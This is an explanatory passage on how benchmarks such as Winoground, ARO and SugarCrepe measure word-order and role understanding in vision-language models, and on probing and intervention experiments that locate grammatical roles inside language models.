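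Anudeep and Poddar (2026), in *Where Compositionality Hides*, removed from each image vector the part that points towards the average of the two caption vectors, and proved that this never changes which caption scores higher for an image. CLIP's group score rose from 9.0% to 31.0%, the same as its text score, so the whole 22-point gap between the two had come from comparing scores across images. Five models of this type gained between 21 and 27 points.

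The remaining failures do concern the captions. CLIP's text score of 31.0% is only a little above the 25% expected by chance, and on the 233 items that rearrange verbs, adjectives or prepositions it is 22.7%. A literal bag-of-words model would score zero because it would give both captions the same score. CLIP gives them different scores, but the difference has little to do with the image. CLIP did much better on 26 items in which the rearrangement also changes a word's part of speech, as in "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". The words in that pair differ slightly, so a model can use something other than their order.

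*Winoground*'s scoring rule also has a large effect on the scores of strong models. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) proposes comparing the total scores of the two possible ways to pair the images with the captions. In the invented example, the correct pairing totals 0.57 and the wrong one 0.55, so the item now passes. Under this rule, GPT-4.1 rose from 69.75% to 91.38%, which the paper presents as the first result above the human score of 85.5%. The model's 91.38% is not comparable with the human score, because chance under the new rule is 50% instead of 16.67%, and the people judged one image and one caption at a time, without knowing that the items came in matched sets. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do much better if they could compare both images and both captions together.

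Some failures on Winoground do not involve linguistic structure. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning about the image and text, and 12.5% had unusual or barely grammatical wording. Some items use photographs from the same series that look very much alike, and most of the 2022 models solved none of those items. Winoground has only 400 items, so setting aside those with difficult images leaves few in any one category.

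### Captions that a model can reject without looking

A larger benchmark, ARO, tests attributes, relations and order separately. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) generated more than 50,000 items from existing labels. The relation items pair an image with two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute items swap adjectives, so the alternative to "the crouched cat and the open door" is a caption about an open cat and a crouched door. The order items offer the original caption and four shuffled versions. One of these reorders groups of three words, and another reorders the words within each group.

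BLIP chose the right caption for 88% of the attribute items and CLIP for 62%, with chance at 50%. On relations, BLIP averaged 66% for spatial relations and 56% for verbs, and it gave "the grass is eating the horse" a probability of 81%. Another model, Flava, was right only 25% of the time on relations. A model that ignored word order would score about 50%, so Flava must have responded to the order in some way but scored the wrong order higher.

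Yuksekgonul and colleagues also suggest why models trained on millions of detailed captions learn so little about word order. CLIP is trained to pick the caption that belongs to an image out of a large batch. The other captions mostly describe different things, so the words alone are enough to identify the right one, whatever their order. To check this, they shuffled the captions in the usual retrieval tests, in which a model searches 1,000 or 5,000 images for the one that matches a caption. Most models did only slightly worse. A model can therefore do well in both training and these tests without learning how word order affects meaning.

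To fix this, they added scrambled captions to the training batches as wrong answers, which raised the ARO scores considerably. But Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, showed that a model can often reject ARO's wrong captions without using the image, because some describe implausible events, such as grass eating a horse, and shuffled captions are usually ungrammatical. They tested two models that received only the captions, one trained to judge plausibility and the other grammar. On nine of ten tasks from ARO and similar benchmarks, these models beat the best of 17 versions of CLIP. A model trained to reject scrambled captions may therefore have learned to recognise bad English.

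Because of this flaw, a model may get a high ARO score without matching words to the image at all. A score near chance is, if anything, stronger evidence of failure, since the model did not use even the easy clue.

SugarCrepe, by Hsieh and colleagues, replaces the mechanical rearrangements with captions written by ChatGPT. For "man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches", the older method produces "group swinging tennis racket while man of people watches". SugarCrepe instead uses "group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches", which makes sense, so a model needs the image to reject it. People removed any new caption that was still true of the photograph. The researchers then discarded items until the plausibility and grammar models scored the wrong caption higher as often, and by as much, as the right one. This removes the clues that those two models can detect,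 though another model might still find others. The researchers left out fully shuffled captions because these are hardly ever plausible. Of the 7,512 items, 912 exchange objects or attributes. The rest replace or add words, so a model that ignores word order could in principle solve them.

In *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality*, Li, Huang and Tian (2026) hid words for attributes and relations in captions and trained CLIP to recover them from the image. This raised its accuracy on ARO from 58.7% to 73.1% on relations, from 62.7% to 68.5% on attributes and from 54.1% to 76.0% on order, where chance is 20%. The largest gain was on the order items, which are the easiest to solve from the text alone. Accuracy also rose by 8.3 points on SugarCrepe's relation items, but those items replace the relation with a different one, so a model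 can solve them without using word order. The results are good evidence that the new model understands relations better, but weaker evidence that it makes better use of word order.

In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) examined whether such gains came from recognising the parts of a caption better or from keeping better track of them in a full caption. They substituted a single object, attribute or relation in a short caption to test whether models could recognise it, then made the same substitution in a longer caption. They balanced the items so that three text-only models stayed at chance. CLIP was right about 69.5% of the short captions and lost 2.3% of that accuracy in the longer ones. CE-CLIP, which gained the most on SugarCrepe of the CLIP versions they tested, was right about 72.6% but lost 3.7%. Its higher SugarCrepe score thus came from recognising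 the parts better, while it became slightly worse at keeping track of them.

### Looking for roles inside the model

A model may fail an item about an image because it processes the image poorly, or pass by using a crude rule such as choosing the first noun. Experiments on the model's internal representations can help with both problems, since they don't depend on its final answer about the image.

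Papadimitriou and colleagues swapped the subject and object in sentences and found that small classifiers could usually identify the nouns' new roles from the internal representations of BERT and GPT-2. They had trained the classifiers on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences. They swapped only nouns that were both singular or both plural, so that the verb still agreed with its subject, and skipped nouns that were part of longer names or compounds.

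Such a result provides evidence that accuracy on a task like MNLI can't, because a model may represent roles correctly without needing them to answer. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, and the classifiers here learned their task from labelled examples that the model did not have.

To find out whether a model uses a representation, an experimenter can change it and see what the model does next. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with word roles. They started from a hypothesis about how a network might store a sentence:

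representation = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a list of numbers that stands for a word, and each r is a list that stands for a role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a table for each word-role pair. W and b convert the sum of these tables into the network's own format. If a network only added up the word lists, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same sum. The formula gives them different sums because it pairs "dog" with the subject role in the first sentence and the object role in the second, and the reverse for "man".

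The researchers fitted the formula to the internal representations of GPT-OSS-20b, a language model with public weights, while it did six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. The three grammar tasks were turning sentences into the passive, the present tense and questions. The researchers then replaced the model's representations of the input with those from the formula and let the model finish the task. With roles suited to each task, the model's average accuracy was never more than 2.4 points below normal. Giving every word the same role, which makes the formula a bag of words, worked less well on all six tasks.

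The formula is a sum, so a word's role can be changed by subtracting one part and adding another. For "the economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted the part for "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added the part for "polite" as an adjective describing the subject. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the polite economists stopped the tourists", although the input text had not changed. Across 31 kinds of edit, including changes to numbers and to code, the model gave the intended output 90.3% of the time. In the present-tense task, moving an adjective worked 98.0% of the time, moving a relative clause 95.8% and moving a prepositional phrase 89.2%.

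This is stronger evidence than a classifier can give, since the output changes to match the edited role. An edit may put the network into a state that would never occur naturally, but an edit that only disrupted the model would be unlikely to produce the one sentence the hypothesis predicts. McCoy and colleagues also checked whether their edits had changed only a word's position in the sequence. In the passive and present-tense tasks, edits based on the sentence's grammar succeeded, while edits based only on linear order mostly failed.

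The edits also showed where the model keeps this information. Editing a word's representation alone was nearly enough to replace it with another word. Changing a word's role also required editing the representations of later words, and accuracy dropped substantially without those edits. A classifier that examines one noun at a time may therefore miss part of what a model represents about roles.

Another experiment in the same study found that, in seven language models, the representation of the full stop at the end of a sentence held much of the preceding text. For sentences with varied grammar, a formula based on each word's position reproduced this information better than one based on its syntactic role. A model can thus represent word order in one place and grammatical roles in another.

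GPT-OSS needed to use roles in these experiments, because turning a sentence into the passive requires knowing its subject and object. The sentences also used nouns for occupations, such as "poet" and "spy", and either person could plausibly help or avoid the other. The results don't show that the model relies on roles when the words alone settle the answer, as they do for most items in many benchmarks. An experimenter could test that with the same kind of edit, by swapping the subject and object inside the model, but not in the text, while it processes an ordinary inference item. The test would be whether the model's answer changes when the new roles require it.
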